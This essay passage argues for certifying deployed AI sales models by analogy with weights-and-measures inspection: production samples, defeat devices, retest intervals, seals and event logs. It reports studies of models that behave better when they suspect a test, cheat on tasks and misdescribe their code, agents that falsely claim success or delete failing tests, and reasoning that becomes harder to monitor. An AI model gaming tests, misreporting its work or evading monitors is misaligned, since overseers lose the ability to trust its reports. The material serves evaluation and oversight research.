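An examiner who plants a safety notice in a retailer's documents learns how one copy of a model answers in conversations the examiner arranged, but a certificate would have to cover customers' later conversations. Type approval similarly uses tests of a few samples to approve thousands of instruments in shops. Authorities have seldom had the money to check how well those samples represented the rest. When Australia did check, the results were often poor.

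### Approved samples and production instruments

An Australian article that OIML reprinted in 2011 found little evidence that manufacturers submit "gold-plated" samples for approval. But samples can be unusually good without trickery. A manufacturer is unlikely to submit an instrument it has doubts about, and many authorities asked for the manufacturer's own test results with the application, which made a good sample even more likely.

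Clearer evidence of a gap came in the late 1980s, when Australia's National Standards Commission tested sixteen load cells of the kinds intended for a weighbridge upgrade in a small South Pacific country. The cells came from different manufacturers, and all had approval in Australia and other countries. An approval states how many steps a load cell can divide its range into. Only one of the sixteen performed well enough to justify that number, and some reached less than 20 per cent of the required standard. Although the sample was small, fifteen failures are too many to attribute to chance.

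Officials found other differences by accident. Some production models lacked the screening that protected the approved sample's display from radio interference, or the ferrite beads (small magnetic rings that suppress interference) on its data cable. An inspector with only a set of weights would usually miss these differences.

In 2001 the Australian government began paying for tests on production instruments of approved designs, limited to the properties that inspectors cannot check in the field. About a quarter of the just over 80 instruments failed: 15 had minor failures, with errors of up to one and a half times the limit for type approval, and 6 had larger errors. Suppliers volunteered the instruments, so the worst may not have been tested. They had good reason to cooperate, since the tests were free and minor failures carried no penalty. Many asked the makers to look for the cause of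 a minor failure, and those with major failures withdrew the product until it was fixed.

An instrument can also match the approved sample exactly and still fail in use. OIML describes a hospital that bought many electronic thermometers after they had performed well in laboratory tests. On the wards, they often gave wrong readings because of the electromagnetic field from a nearby radio station.

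### Instruments that work correctly only under test

The thermometers gave the hospital misleading readings without anyone intending it, but in Los Angeles in 1998, prosecutors charged four men over computer chips that made petrol pumps overstate how much fuel they had delivered. Drivers had complained of paying for more petrol than their tanks could hold. According to press accounts, the pumps delivered the right amount when someone drew exactly five or ten gallons, the volumes inspectors normally used.

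If the press accounts are right, the Los Angeles pumps didn't need a remote switch like the one in the Spanish "turbo" devices, because the inspectors' routine itself caused the pumps to read correctly. The fraud would have been much easier to find if the inspectors had drawn a different volume on each visit.

In the best-known case of this kind, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen in September 2015 of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million of its cars worldwide had the software. The laboratories had measured the exhaust correctly, so more precise equipment would not have helped. The discrepancy came to light after researchers at West Virginia University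 put portable instruments in cars and drove them on ordinary roads.

From September 2017, the European Union required new types of car to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test. At first it allowed them to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. That was generous to manufacturers, but it put a legal limit on the difference between test and use.

Engineers wrote Volkswagen's software, so investigators could look for it in the code and ask who had ordered it. A language model may learn during training to behave differently under test, even if nobody programmed or wanted it to. An examiner who suspects this can't look for a line of code that causes it, and may have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

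### The tested version and the product on sale

Manufacturing variation is a much smaller problem for AI because copies of a model's weights are identical, unlike load cells from the same production line, which differ slightly. If the examiner has the same weights as the customer, a company cannot improve its result by picking a good unit. Differences between the tested model and the one in use come from the version, the safeguards around it and the instructions it works under.

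Outside evaluators often receive an early version of a model. In its summary of a predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) gives observations dated 23 September about a snapshot that it calls "Model 3 Early" in another report. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, almost seven weeks later. The evaluation concerned skill at AI research, and a few more weeks of work on the model might make little difference to its conclusions. Late changes would matter more for a certificate that allows only a small percentage of false statements.

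One set of model weights may also become several products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one of its tests on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards switched off, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. This is a sensible way to look for dangerous abilities that safeguards might hide, but ordinary customers never use that version, and a safeguard that blocks or redirects an answer changes what they learn.

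The kettle retailer then adds its own instructions and documents, and updates after release may change the system again. Testing the bare model therefore cannot replace testing the system in use, just as testing a load cell on a laboratory bench cannot replace testing the finished scale in the shop.

### How often models suspect a test

Even an exact copy of the product may behave differently if it recognises the test. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's judgement, right or wrong, that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. The technical report behind it (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected. In 96 per cent of episodes in one test before release,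 Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

That figure is easy to overinterpret, because it comes from a single test and considering a possibility is weaker than believing it. It also needs to be compared with ordinary use. If Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation just as often when talking to customers, the figure would give an examiner little evidence about whether the test was misleading.

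How often a model says it suspects a test is a poor guide to how often it recognises one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from a policy institute, cites AISI's earlier results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 and 11 per cent. Awareness had therefore risen, but anyone who counted only disclosures would have concluded that it had fallen by about four-fifths.

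The same doubt applies to a result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The news site Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found the model voicing awareness of an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower rate may mean that GPT-5.6 was aware of being tested less often, or only that it mentioned this less often. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing such awareness.

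Anthropic has therefore looked for awareness of being tested inside the model as well as in its words. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method, drawing on the company's published assessment of Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity goes through the transcript of each audit conversation, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score from 2 to 5 means signs of awareness are weak or unconnected to anything the model did, while a score of 6 or more means the awareness shaped a concrete choice.

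Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5, all earlier models. The 43 per cent figure is closer to what a certifier needs than AISI's 96 per cent, because it counts only cases where the suspicion seems to have mattered. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. If an inspector reported that the weather had influenced 43 per cent of a scale's readings, the grocer would still need to know whether the scale was reading heavy or light, and by how many grams.

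### Whether suspicion changes the result

In several experiments, researchers have changed what a model believes about its situation and compared its behaviour. In a talk summarised in Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), the head of Apollo Research reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test, and decreased when they added it. This suggests that ordinary tests make a model look better behaved than it is in use.

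A small experiment from November 2026 bears more directly on honesty. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. In one condition, the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding that line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but reduced that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

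On a benchmark of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and the next best model, Opus 5.5, about 30 per cent. Some of Fable's cases looked at first like mistakes by the grader, but on closer reading peralice found that Fable had misdescribed its own code. Fable also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had a known flaw. The post concludes that Fable 5.2 seems to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5. If that is right, a certifier who relied on the traps would have reported a threefold improvement that customers would not have noticed.

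Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six models made the right decision less often in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of the evaluation's purpose.

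Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Simply saying that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming an objective made a large difference, but the true objective and a false one had opposite effects. A model might, for example, ignore a warning because it thinks the test is about finishing the job. A sales model asked about a kettle's defects might think it is being tested on honesty or on obedience to the retailer, and the two guesses could lead it to give opposite answers.

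The plain statement had no clear effect in Hsu and Arnesen's experiments but a large one on Fable 5.2. The tasks and models differed, and peralice's added line also named a vague objective, so the results do not necessarily conflict. None of these experiments measured how often a model contradicts its own unpressured answers, as MASK does. Whether evaluation awareness raises or lowers that kind of honesty score is still unknown. Researchers could find out by running the same MASK items several times, each time with a different explanation of the test's purpose.

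A little algebra shows when suspicion would spoil a certificate. Let *s*₁ be the share of test conversations in which the model suspects a test, and *s*₂ the share of customers' conversations in which it does. Let *a* be its rate of false denials when it suspects a test, and *b* the rate when it does not. If nothing else differs between the two settings, then:

rate under test − rate in use = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) × (*a* − *b*)

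Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of test conversations and 10 per cent of customers' conversations. Suppose also that its false-denial rate is 7 per cent when it suspects a test and 34 per cent when it does not, as peralice found for cheating. The examiner would measure a false-denial rate of about 8 per cent, but the rate in customers' conversations would be about 31 per cent.

The difference disappears if either bracket is zero. A model may therefore suspect tests constantly and still give a fair result, as long as it suspects them just as often in ordinary use or behaves the same way regardless. Anthropic aims for consistent behavior. Under the written principles it trains Claude on, the model may say that it suspects a test, but should behave as if the consequences may be real. Keeping suspicion equally common in tests and in use depends on the examiner, who can try to make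 tests resemble ordinary use.

### Posing as a customer

An examiner who uses the retailer's website like anyone else gets the current version of the model, with all its safeguards, instructions and documents. The company cannot choose the sample. In the Australian programme, suppliers chose which instruments to hand over, and the programme would have been stronger if officials had bought them in shops.

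The best honesty test described so far requires placing an invented safety notice among the retailer's documents, which an ordinary customer cannot do. The examiner could instead use a genuine recall by choosing a product with a published recall notice, finding retailers that still sell it, and asking each retailer's model whether the product has any known defects. The examiner would know the right answer from the notice, without any help from the retailer.

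An inspector could not tell from a wrong answer alone whether the model had lied or the retailer had withheld the notice from it, though the customer would be in danger either way. The inspector could then demand the documents and the record of the conversation to find the cause.

Test purchases of AI are also far cheaper than test purchases of petrol. One examiner could hold hundreds of conversations in a day, but hundreds of similar questions about recalls would soon look unusual. The examiner should therefore vary the wording, the product and the time of day, much as a pump inspector should vary the volume. Some conversations should mention the defect only in passing, because real customers often do.

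The examiner must keep both the company and the model from identifying which conversations are tests. With the company, this takes ordinary care over accounts and payments. It is harder with the model, because invented customers may be tidier or more persistent than real ones, and a model trained on millions of conversations may detect the difference. The examiner also cannot use probes.

### Using real conversations

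OIML describes a way to check weighbridges using real transactions instead of invented ones. An official picks at random a lorry that has just been weighed and asks the driver to take it to a more accurate weighbridge nearby. The comparison covers everything that happened at the first weighbridge, including operator mistakes. But the lorry's weight can change on the way, because it burns fuel and may pick up or lose snow, and some drivers object to the detour.

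Developers have begun to do something similar before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from June 2026, OpenAI takes the beginnings of real conversations from a recent deployment, stripped of identifying details, and has the new model continue them. OpenAI says developers usually test with a mixture of synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts and real ones chosen for their difficulty. This mixture helps to find faults but cannot show how often they will occur. OpenAI adds that models may recognise these tests, and that the tests may miss new kinds of misbehaviour.

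OpenAI has also applied the method to agents that use tools, and has used the results in deployment decisions. The kettle retailer could adopt a simple version. Before switching to a new model, it would give that model the current documents and have it respond to the customer messages from last month's conversations. An examiner could then compare its answers to questions about defects with the safety notices.

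A replay becomes less realistic the longer it runs. If the new model answers differently from the old one, the customer's next message may no longer make sense, and someone has to simulate the customer from then on. Past conversations also contain few questions about newly discovered defects. Because the company holds the conversations, an examiner should draw them at random from the full record rather than accept the company's selection.

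The most direct evidence comes from conversations that have already taken place. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software, drawn from a public collection and from the research organisation Transluce's own work. In about 2 per cent of sessions, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent, asked to convert a set of tests, deleted one it could not convert and announced that the conversion was complete.

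The researchers ran no special test, so nothing in the conversation could have revealed one. The files also gave them a reference for checking the agent's description of its work. Reviewing a sales model's conversations would work equally well for claims about recalls, guarantees and orders. However, the review comes after some customers have already been misled, and outsiders read what those customers wrote. The second drawback matters more for a model that gives medical advice than for one that sells kettles.

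### Making ordinary use look like a test

The formula allows for the reverse approach, which is to make the model suspect that customers are testing it. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026), a forum proposal that has attracted little attention, suggests making real use resemble a safety evaluation. The proposal is aimed at a model that behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it is sure that nobody is testing it. More realistic tests would not catch such a model, because it already treats doubtful cases as tests. But it would have fewer chances to misbehave if it could rarely be sure that it was not being tested.

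When any customer might be an inspector, regular test purchases probably keep some shopkeepers honest. With language models, this approach might backfire. All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study made worse decisions in evaluations, so a model that believes every user is testing it might serve users worse. It would be wise to measure that effect on the particular model before deliberately making it unsure whether it is being tested.

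### A duty to design for inspection

In all these methods, the examiner has to work around a system that nobody built for inspection. The European Union's Measuring Instruments Directive makes the manufacturer responsible for part of this work. An instrument must be designed to allow "ready evaluation of its conformity" with the requirements. It must also let officials check its measurements after it has gone on sale, with special equipment or software built in if necessary, and its manual must describe the test procedure. It must not have any feature likely to make fraud easier.

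The last rule would be hard to apply to evaluation awareness. As cheema notes, awareness has increased along with general ability, and a model that can tell what a customer really wants can probably also tell when a customer is behaving oddly. Written reasoning that an examiner can read is a more practical counterpart to the duty to permit evaluation. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. A model that reasons in plain language before it answers would be highly monitorable, provided the reasoning actually leads to the answer.

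Developers' newer models are becoming harder to inspect through their written reasoning. 凤凰网's report describes an AISI test of how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its previous models, and OpenAI has reported a significant decline in monitorability for Astra. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that a monitor was present, which is a problem if inspectors are supposed to read that reasoning.

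AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. Falsely telling a customer that a kettle has no known defects is easy to hide and takes almost no reasoning. Being able to read a model's reasoning would therefore help an examiner more with an agent that falsifies a long piece of work than with one that tells a customer a one-line lie.

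Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in AI capability must not reduce scrutability. A certification scheme could help enforce that principle without banning anything, by refusing to certify models that examiners cannot adequately inspect. Developers would then have to weigh the value of the certificate against any capability they gained from less readable reasoning. The scheme could also require measures that have little effect on capability, such as complete logs of the tools a model used, a way to replay conversations, and access for probes.

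If a developer gives inspectors a separate way to access a model, the model or the company may be able to tell inspectors from customers and behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did during emissions tests. The separate access could then create the difference it was meant to reveal. Inspectors' tools should therefore connect to the service that customers use, and should record ordinary conversations in the same way as test conversations.

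## How often would a deployed model have to be tested again?

In 2011, OIML reported that Dutch inspectors visited each shop scale and fuel pump only once every four or five years. They planned visits based on the risks and each year's results rather than a fixed timetable. Some American states inspected at fixed intervals. An AI certifier would have to know how quickly and why the system on a retailer's website changes before copying either arrangement.

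### How officials choose an interval

OIML recommends frequent checks for a new kind of instrument whose reliability nobody yet knows. If field data show that it does not deteriorate appreciably during its useful life, officials can lengthen the interval between checks or stop periodic checks. If it deteriorates with age, they should shorten the interval once an instrument has been in service for several years. Officials therefore need performance records for each instrument model and each individual instrument.

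A liquid-in-glass thermometer needs no reverification because it stays accurate until it visibly fails. An electronic thermometer's components age and fail, so OIML would consider checking it regularly where people use it, for example against a glass thermometer.

After repairing an instrument, a repairer can apply a special stamp that lets the owner use it for a short period, such as three weeks, before an official retests it.

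OIML concedes that authorities seldom base retesting intervals on long-term tests. They rely on experience and advice from abroad, and nearly every interested party except repairers prefers longer intervals. A publicly funded Czech study in 2003 and 2004 therefore tested water meters as they came out of the network, before anyone cleaned or repaired them.

In one network, 18 per cent of the meters were outside the limits after one year and 24 per cent after six. In a second network, 53 per cent of meters of the same type were outside the limits after two years, 76 per cent after four and 65 per cent after six. The rise in the first network amounts to three more failures among 50 meters, which could easily be chance. The testers also applied the limits for newly verified meters, which are usually stricter than those for meters in use. Neither point explains the gap between the networks. OIML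 reports that the results depended much more on local conditions, such as the pipes and the water quality, than on the type or size of meter, though it wanted more data before drawing final conclusions. An authority that used data from the first network to set one interval for this type of meter would have badly misjudged the second.

### Why an AI service changes

A deployed language model needs retesting mainly because the service and the questions its users ask usually change. The model's weights do not wear, so without those changes it would need retesting no more often than a glass thermometer.

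*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists what a provider can change after release. Some changes affect the weights, through further training or through numerical compression, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model costs less to run. Many more affect the system around the weights, which the kettle retailer also partly controls. That system includes the model's instructions (the system prompt), the tools it may use, the documents it retrieves, the filters that block some answers, and the routing that determines which model receives a question.

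The users and their questions also change. Suppose the retailer's model falsely denies a defect in 1 per cent of questions about new kettles and 6 per cent of questions about second-hand ones. If questions about second-hand kettles grow from a tenth of the total to half, the overall rate rises from 1.5 to 3.5 per cent, even though the model has not changed.

Outside sources of information can also change. *ProbeID* (2026) describes an experiment that repeatedly sent the same requests to outside tools used by AI agents. Over 77 days, seven tools drifted from their original answers while every recorded version number stayed the same. One tool's divergence score rose from 0.10 after a day to the maximum of 1.00 after 55 days.

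### Changes behind an unchanged name

A model's name does not reliably show whether the model has changed. Abraham and Bucknall found in DeepSeek's release notes that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten releases in nineteen months, or about one every two months.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to simulated users with delusions or conspiracy theories. They compared their October 2025 results for "gpt-5-chat-latest" with another project's August results from the same opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviour (such as reinforcing a delusion) outweighed helpful behaviour (such as pushing back) by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a ratio of the same order. Although the model's behaviour had improved, a verdict based on the August results would have been wrong by October.

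A change may also reach only some users. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports how Grok 4 scored a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025 the website version gave scores from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later it gave 70 to 75. The average through the API, which software developers use, was 24.8 both times, which suggests that the website's set-up had changed rather than the model's weights. In November, Elon Musk shared a post that cited sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts, but the company published no documentation.

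Providers also offer dated names that should refer to one fixed version. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment run on GPT-4o under the same dated name eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The measured effect averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The paper infers an unannounced update, but this is a single case, and a fault in the experimenters' software could also produce exact zeros. A certificate should record the version, the form of the request and the date of service, all of which Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, treats as part of the system measured.

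Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the best estimate of how often such changes happen. They sent a single letter to 189 model services every hour for more than four months of 2025 and recorded the probabilities of the first piece of text in each reply. They flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes came at random at that rate, 58 per cent of services would change at least once between annual tests. Their method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, so some of the changes may have made little difference to users.

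The rate varied greatly between providers. It was 2.2 changes a year at Fireworks, while OpenAI's 19 services showed none, although the average rate would have predicted about six. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, so fixed public weights did not keep the service stable. As with the Czech water meters, a sensible testing interval would depend on who runs the service as well as on the model.

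Similarly, *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the quality of one commercially used AI agent shifted when the operator deployed its own changes, while the public launch of the supplier's new model made no clear difference. One of the operator's changes raised the overall quality index by 0.20 standard deviations but also the rate of critical failures by 4.7 percentage points.

### Six weeks in fifty-two

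Suppose the kettle retailer's service receives an update every six weeks, slightly more often than deepseek-chat did, and an examiner tests it once a year, on the day a new version goes live. The tested version runs for six weeks, and for the other 46 weeks of the year customers use versions that nobody has examined.

If updates come every *u* weeks and tests every *T* weeks, and *T* is longer than *u*, the tested version is in use for at most *u*/*T* of the time. Here that is 6/52, or 12 per cent. Quarterly tests would raise the limit to 6/13, or 46 per cent. The true share is usually lower, because an examiner who arrives on a random day finds a version with, on average, three weeks left in use. A slow examination could finish after the version has been replaced. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and this retailer would have replaced the version under test by then.

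These percentages measure how much of the year the certificate describes the system in use. They do not measure how often the certificate is wrong, because the untested versions may be perfectly good. Covering the whole year would take eight or nine full examinations.

### What should prompt a retest

An AI service should be retested mainly when it is modified, as a scale is after a repair. Fixed schedules suit gradual, hidden deterioration, such as drift in a scale's load cell, but whoever updates an AI service knows when the update happened. Periodic tests are still useful as a backstop, because customers' questions change without any update and companies may not report every change.

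*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) compares aviation certification with AI governance. It argues that a governance document should list the events that end its validity, set a time limit that applies even if none of them occurs, and name who must start the revalidation. The paper finds that no current AI governance instrument does all this, so by default these instruments remain valid indefinitely.

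Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" is treated as a new system and needs a new assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

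Planned changes do not always require retesting. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes how a provider may set limits on a learning system's future changes and have the changes within those limits assessed in advance. The certifier of the retailer's chatbot could use this approach for routine additions to the product documents. If every new document ended the certificate, the retailer would have a reason to delay adding safety notices.

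The EU's definition is weak because a provider often can't know whether a change affects compliance until the change has been tested. A provider that runs no test could sincerely conclude that it has made no substantial change. Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers that are easier to check. A large shift in the model's abilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, and a measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. Providers would also have to log any change to a component, such as a filter or system prompt, and disclose it by a deadline, even if behaviour seemed the same. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and warn that providers may tune their systems to the fixed prompts while other behaviour drifts.

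The retailer could also protect itself. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block an update until it meets the deployer's own standards. These checks work only if the supplier lets the retailer keep the old version in the meantime.

Continuous sampling of live conversations needs no report from anyone. OIML describes a similar method for instruments, in which officials plot compliance on a control chart each month and look for a cause when it falls too low. Suppose the certified rate of false denials is 2 per cent, and an examiner checks 400 randomly chosen conversations about defects each month. The examiner expects eight false denials and investigates if there are 17 or more, which would happen by chance less than once in 200 months. If the rate rises to 5 per cent, the monthly sample will lead to an investigation about four times out of five. If the rate rises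 only to 3 per cent, that falls to about one time in ten, so a small deterioration may go unnoticed for most of a year.

When failures rise, the examiner can repeat the original test questions to find out whether the system or its users have changed. If the answers are as good as before, users are probably asking different things. Automatic monitoring can also suggest when to retest. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that their hourly check costs about 14 cents a year per service, though it works only where the provider reveals the model's output probabilities.

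### Which updates could pass a short test

An equivalence test checks whether a new version is close enough to the certified one for the certificate to stand. The examiner first has to set a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. Developers who compress models often claim equivalence without setting one. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a numerical margin set in advance or with question-by-question results for the tests behind it. Singh concludes that readers cannot check these claims properly, but does not call any of them false.

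A model's answers can change much more than its overall score. Singh also compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 pairs of test results. The median share of questions that switched between right and wrong was about five times the median change in score, because gains and losses cancel out. The two scores were identical in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

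A new version of a model can improve overall but get worse on some questions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. The score for following instructions rose by 1.9 percentage points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but the success rate fell by at least 20 points on 8.3 per cent of those questions, beyond what chance would explain. An update to the retailer's model could similarly improve its answers about deliveries and worsen those about recalls, so the examiner should ask both versions the same questions and set a separate margin for safety notices.

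The number of questions needed depends on how often the two versions disagree. In Singh's formula, if *d* is the share of questions that only one version gets right and *m* is the margin, the test needs about

*n* = 6.18 × *d* / *m*²

questions. This keeps the risk of passing a version that differs by the margin or more to 5 per cent, and gives a truly equal version an 80 per cent chance of passing. With *d* at 12 per cent, the median in Singh's data, a margin of two percentage points takes 1,855 questions and a margin of one point takes 7,420. If the versions disagree on only 4 per cent of questions, about 620 are enough for the two-point margin. An automatic grader can handle such numbers, but a handful of spot checks would prove very little.

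Some apparent drift comes from the test itself. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that every chatbot's scores jumped from one day to the next, and attributed most of the jump to a change in question order. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) begins with a null test, questioning an unchanged model twice to see how much the results vary by chance.

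Kaplan's main experiment shows how a short test can miss a serious change. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, then tested whether the model would seek more resources or influence than its task needed. When the model reasoned before answering, it gave the acceptable answer about as often as a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it did so 30 percentage points less often. A company that shortens or disables reasoning to save money could therefore expose a fault that the examiner never saw, so the test has to cover every reasoning setting in use. The experiment also suggests that training on one subject can alter behaviour on another, which makes it hard to know which few questions would be enough to test a retrained model. Kaplan used two small models and caused the change deliberately, so ordinary updates may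 alter behaviour much less.

Small losses can also add up. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests keeping a safety argument current by comparing each new version with the one before. If the retailer's service had eight updates between annual tests, and each could lose up to two points and still pass, the service could end the year 16 points worse. The examiner should compare every update with the certified version, using that version's stored answers.

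*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots, would require targeted tests after minor changes and a renewed evaluation after changes to core behaviour. *R-BED* (2026) offers a way to sort one from the other. For each piece of evidence, a register lists the components it depends on. A change to one of them may then have no effect, require a person to confirm that the evidence still holds, or require a retest. For the kettle retailer, the evidence above supports something like this:

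| Change | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| New products or safety notices in the documents | It stands, if the first test covered routine additions |
| Compression, or new hardware | Equivalence test |
| New instructions, tools, filters or method of retrieval | Equivalence test, with extra questions on whatever the change could affect |
| Less reasoning before each answer, or none | Equivalence test at the new setting |
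| Further training, or a different model | It ends until the service passes a full test |
| A new use, such as medical advice | It ends until the service passes a full test |

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Adding one sentence that instructs the model not to discuss defects could do more harm than changing suppliers, and the equivalence test should detect that change.

Some updates, such as a retrained model that closes a security hole, cannot wait for a full test. For these, the certifier could issue a provisional certificate, equivalent to the repairer's stamp, that is valid for three weeks during the examination. But if the model were updated every six weeks and every update needed a provisional certificate, the service would run on one for half the year.

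## Can changes to a certified model be made visible?

A rule that further training invalidates a certificate works only if someone outside the company finds out about the training. Scale inspectors have the same problem, because they may see a scale only once in several years, and the owner has it in between. If a seal that was intact at one visit is broken at the next, whoever had the scale has to explain why.

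A seal therefore assigns responsibility as well as providing evidence. The current *Software Guide* from WELMEC (2026), the association of European legal metrology authorities, advises that the user of an instrument is responsible for checking its hardware seals periodically. This is simple for a grocer, who controls the whole scale. Several companies may share control of an AI service. The developer keeps the weights, a hosting company may run them, and the retailer writes the instructions. A single seal on the whole service would show that something had changed, but not which company had changed it. In Handbook 44, Baucom and colleagues address a similar case by requiring that, when several weighing elements share one provision for sealing, the system identify a change to any one of them individually.

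### From wire seals to event logs

A wire or sticker seal is enough if a person has to open the housing to change anything. But on many electronic scales, a technician can change the settings through a menu or a network without opening the housing. Handbook 44 therefore bases the sealing method on how someone can reach the settings.

| How someone can change the settings | Evidence the scale must provide |
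|---|---|
| Only at the scale | A physical seal, or two event counters |
| Remotely, but only through hardware that someone enables at the scale | A physical seal on that hardware, or two event counters |
| Remotely, with at most a password | An event logger |

An event counter rises by one with every change, and nobody can reset it. One counter covers calibration and another covers configuration. OIML's *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023) explains how an inspector uses such a counter. The instrument is permanently marked with the counter's initial value. If the display later shows a different value, the instrument counts as unverified, as it would with a broken seal. The counter shows how many changes were made, but not what they were.

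An event logger also records which setting changed, when, and its new value. Handbook 44 requires space for ten records per sealable setting, up to 1,000 in total, and the inspector must be able to get a printed copy. OIML adds the old value and, where applicable, the source of the change. In one of its examples, a technician must insert a personal smart card to access the settings, and the log records whose card it was.

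An online AI service belongs in the last row of the table because its operators can change it from anywhere. Its nearest equivalent to a seal is therefore a log. If the kettle retailer edited the model's instructions, the log would record the time, the old and new wording, and the account used to make the edit.

### Identification and updates

The European Union's Measuring Instruments Directive applies the same idea to software. Manufacturers must design critical hardware so that it can be secured, and the security measures must provide evidence of any intervention. Manufacturers must also identify and secure critical software, and the instrument must make its software identification easy to obtain. Evidence of an intervention must remain available "for a reasonable period of time", which WELMEC takes to mean the longest expected gap between inspections. Measurement data and important settings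 also need protection against accidental and deliberate corruption in storage and transmission.

OIML requires a new identification whenever the software changes in any way. A name like "deepseek-chat", which stayed the same through ten releases, would not meet that requirement.

The guidance distinguishes two kinds of update. After a verified update, an official should verify the instrument again before anyone uses it for trade. A traced update needs no new verification, but it must not change existing settings and must follow a fixed sequence. The instrument loads the new software, checks that it is intact and comes from the certificate holder, installs it, logs the event and only then activates it. If either check fails, the instrument keeps the old version or stops measuring. The log must also record failed attempts, and the update must not erase it. For the retailer's chatbot, routine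 additions to the product documents could follow the traced procedure, while a retrained model would need the verified one.

WELMEC also wants software-protected instruments to check themselves periodically. After a change that the rules do not expressly allow, the instrument must switch off its display, and its inscriptions must be deleted or marked as invalid. It must also mark its results as invalid or provide evidence that they are invalid. The rule on inscriptions could also apply to an AI service's certificate. The certification mark on the retailer's page would disappear automatically once the running configuration no longer matched the certified one. The service could keep running, but customers would know that the certificate no longer covered it.

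### A fingerprint of the weights

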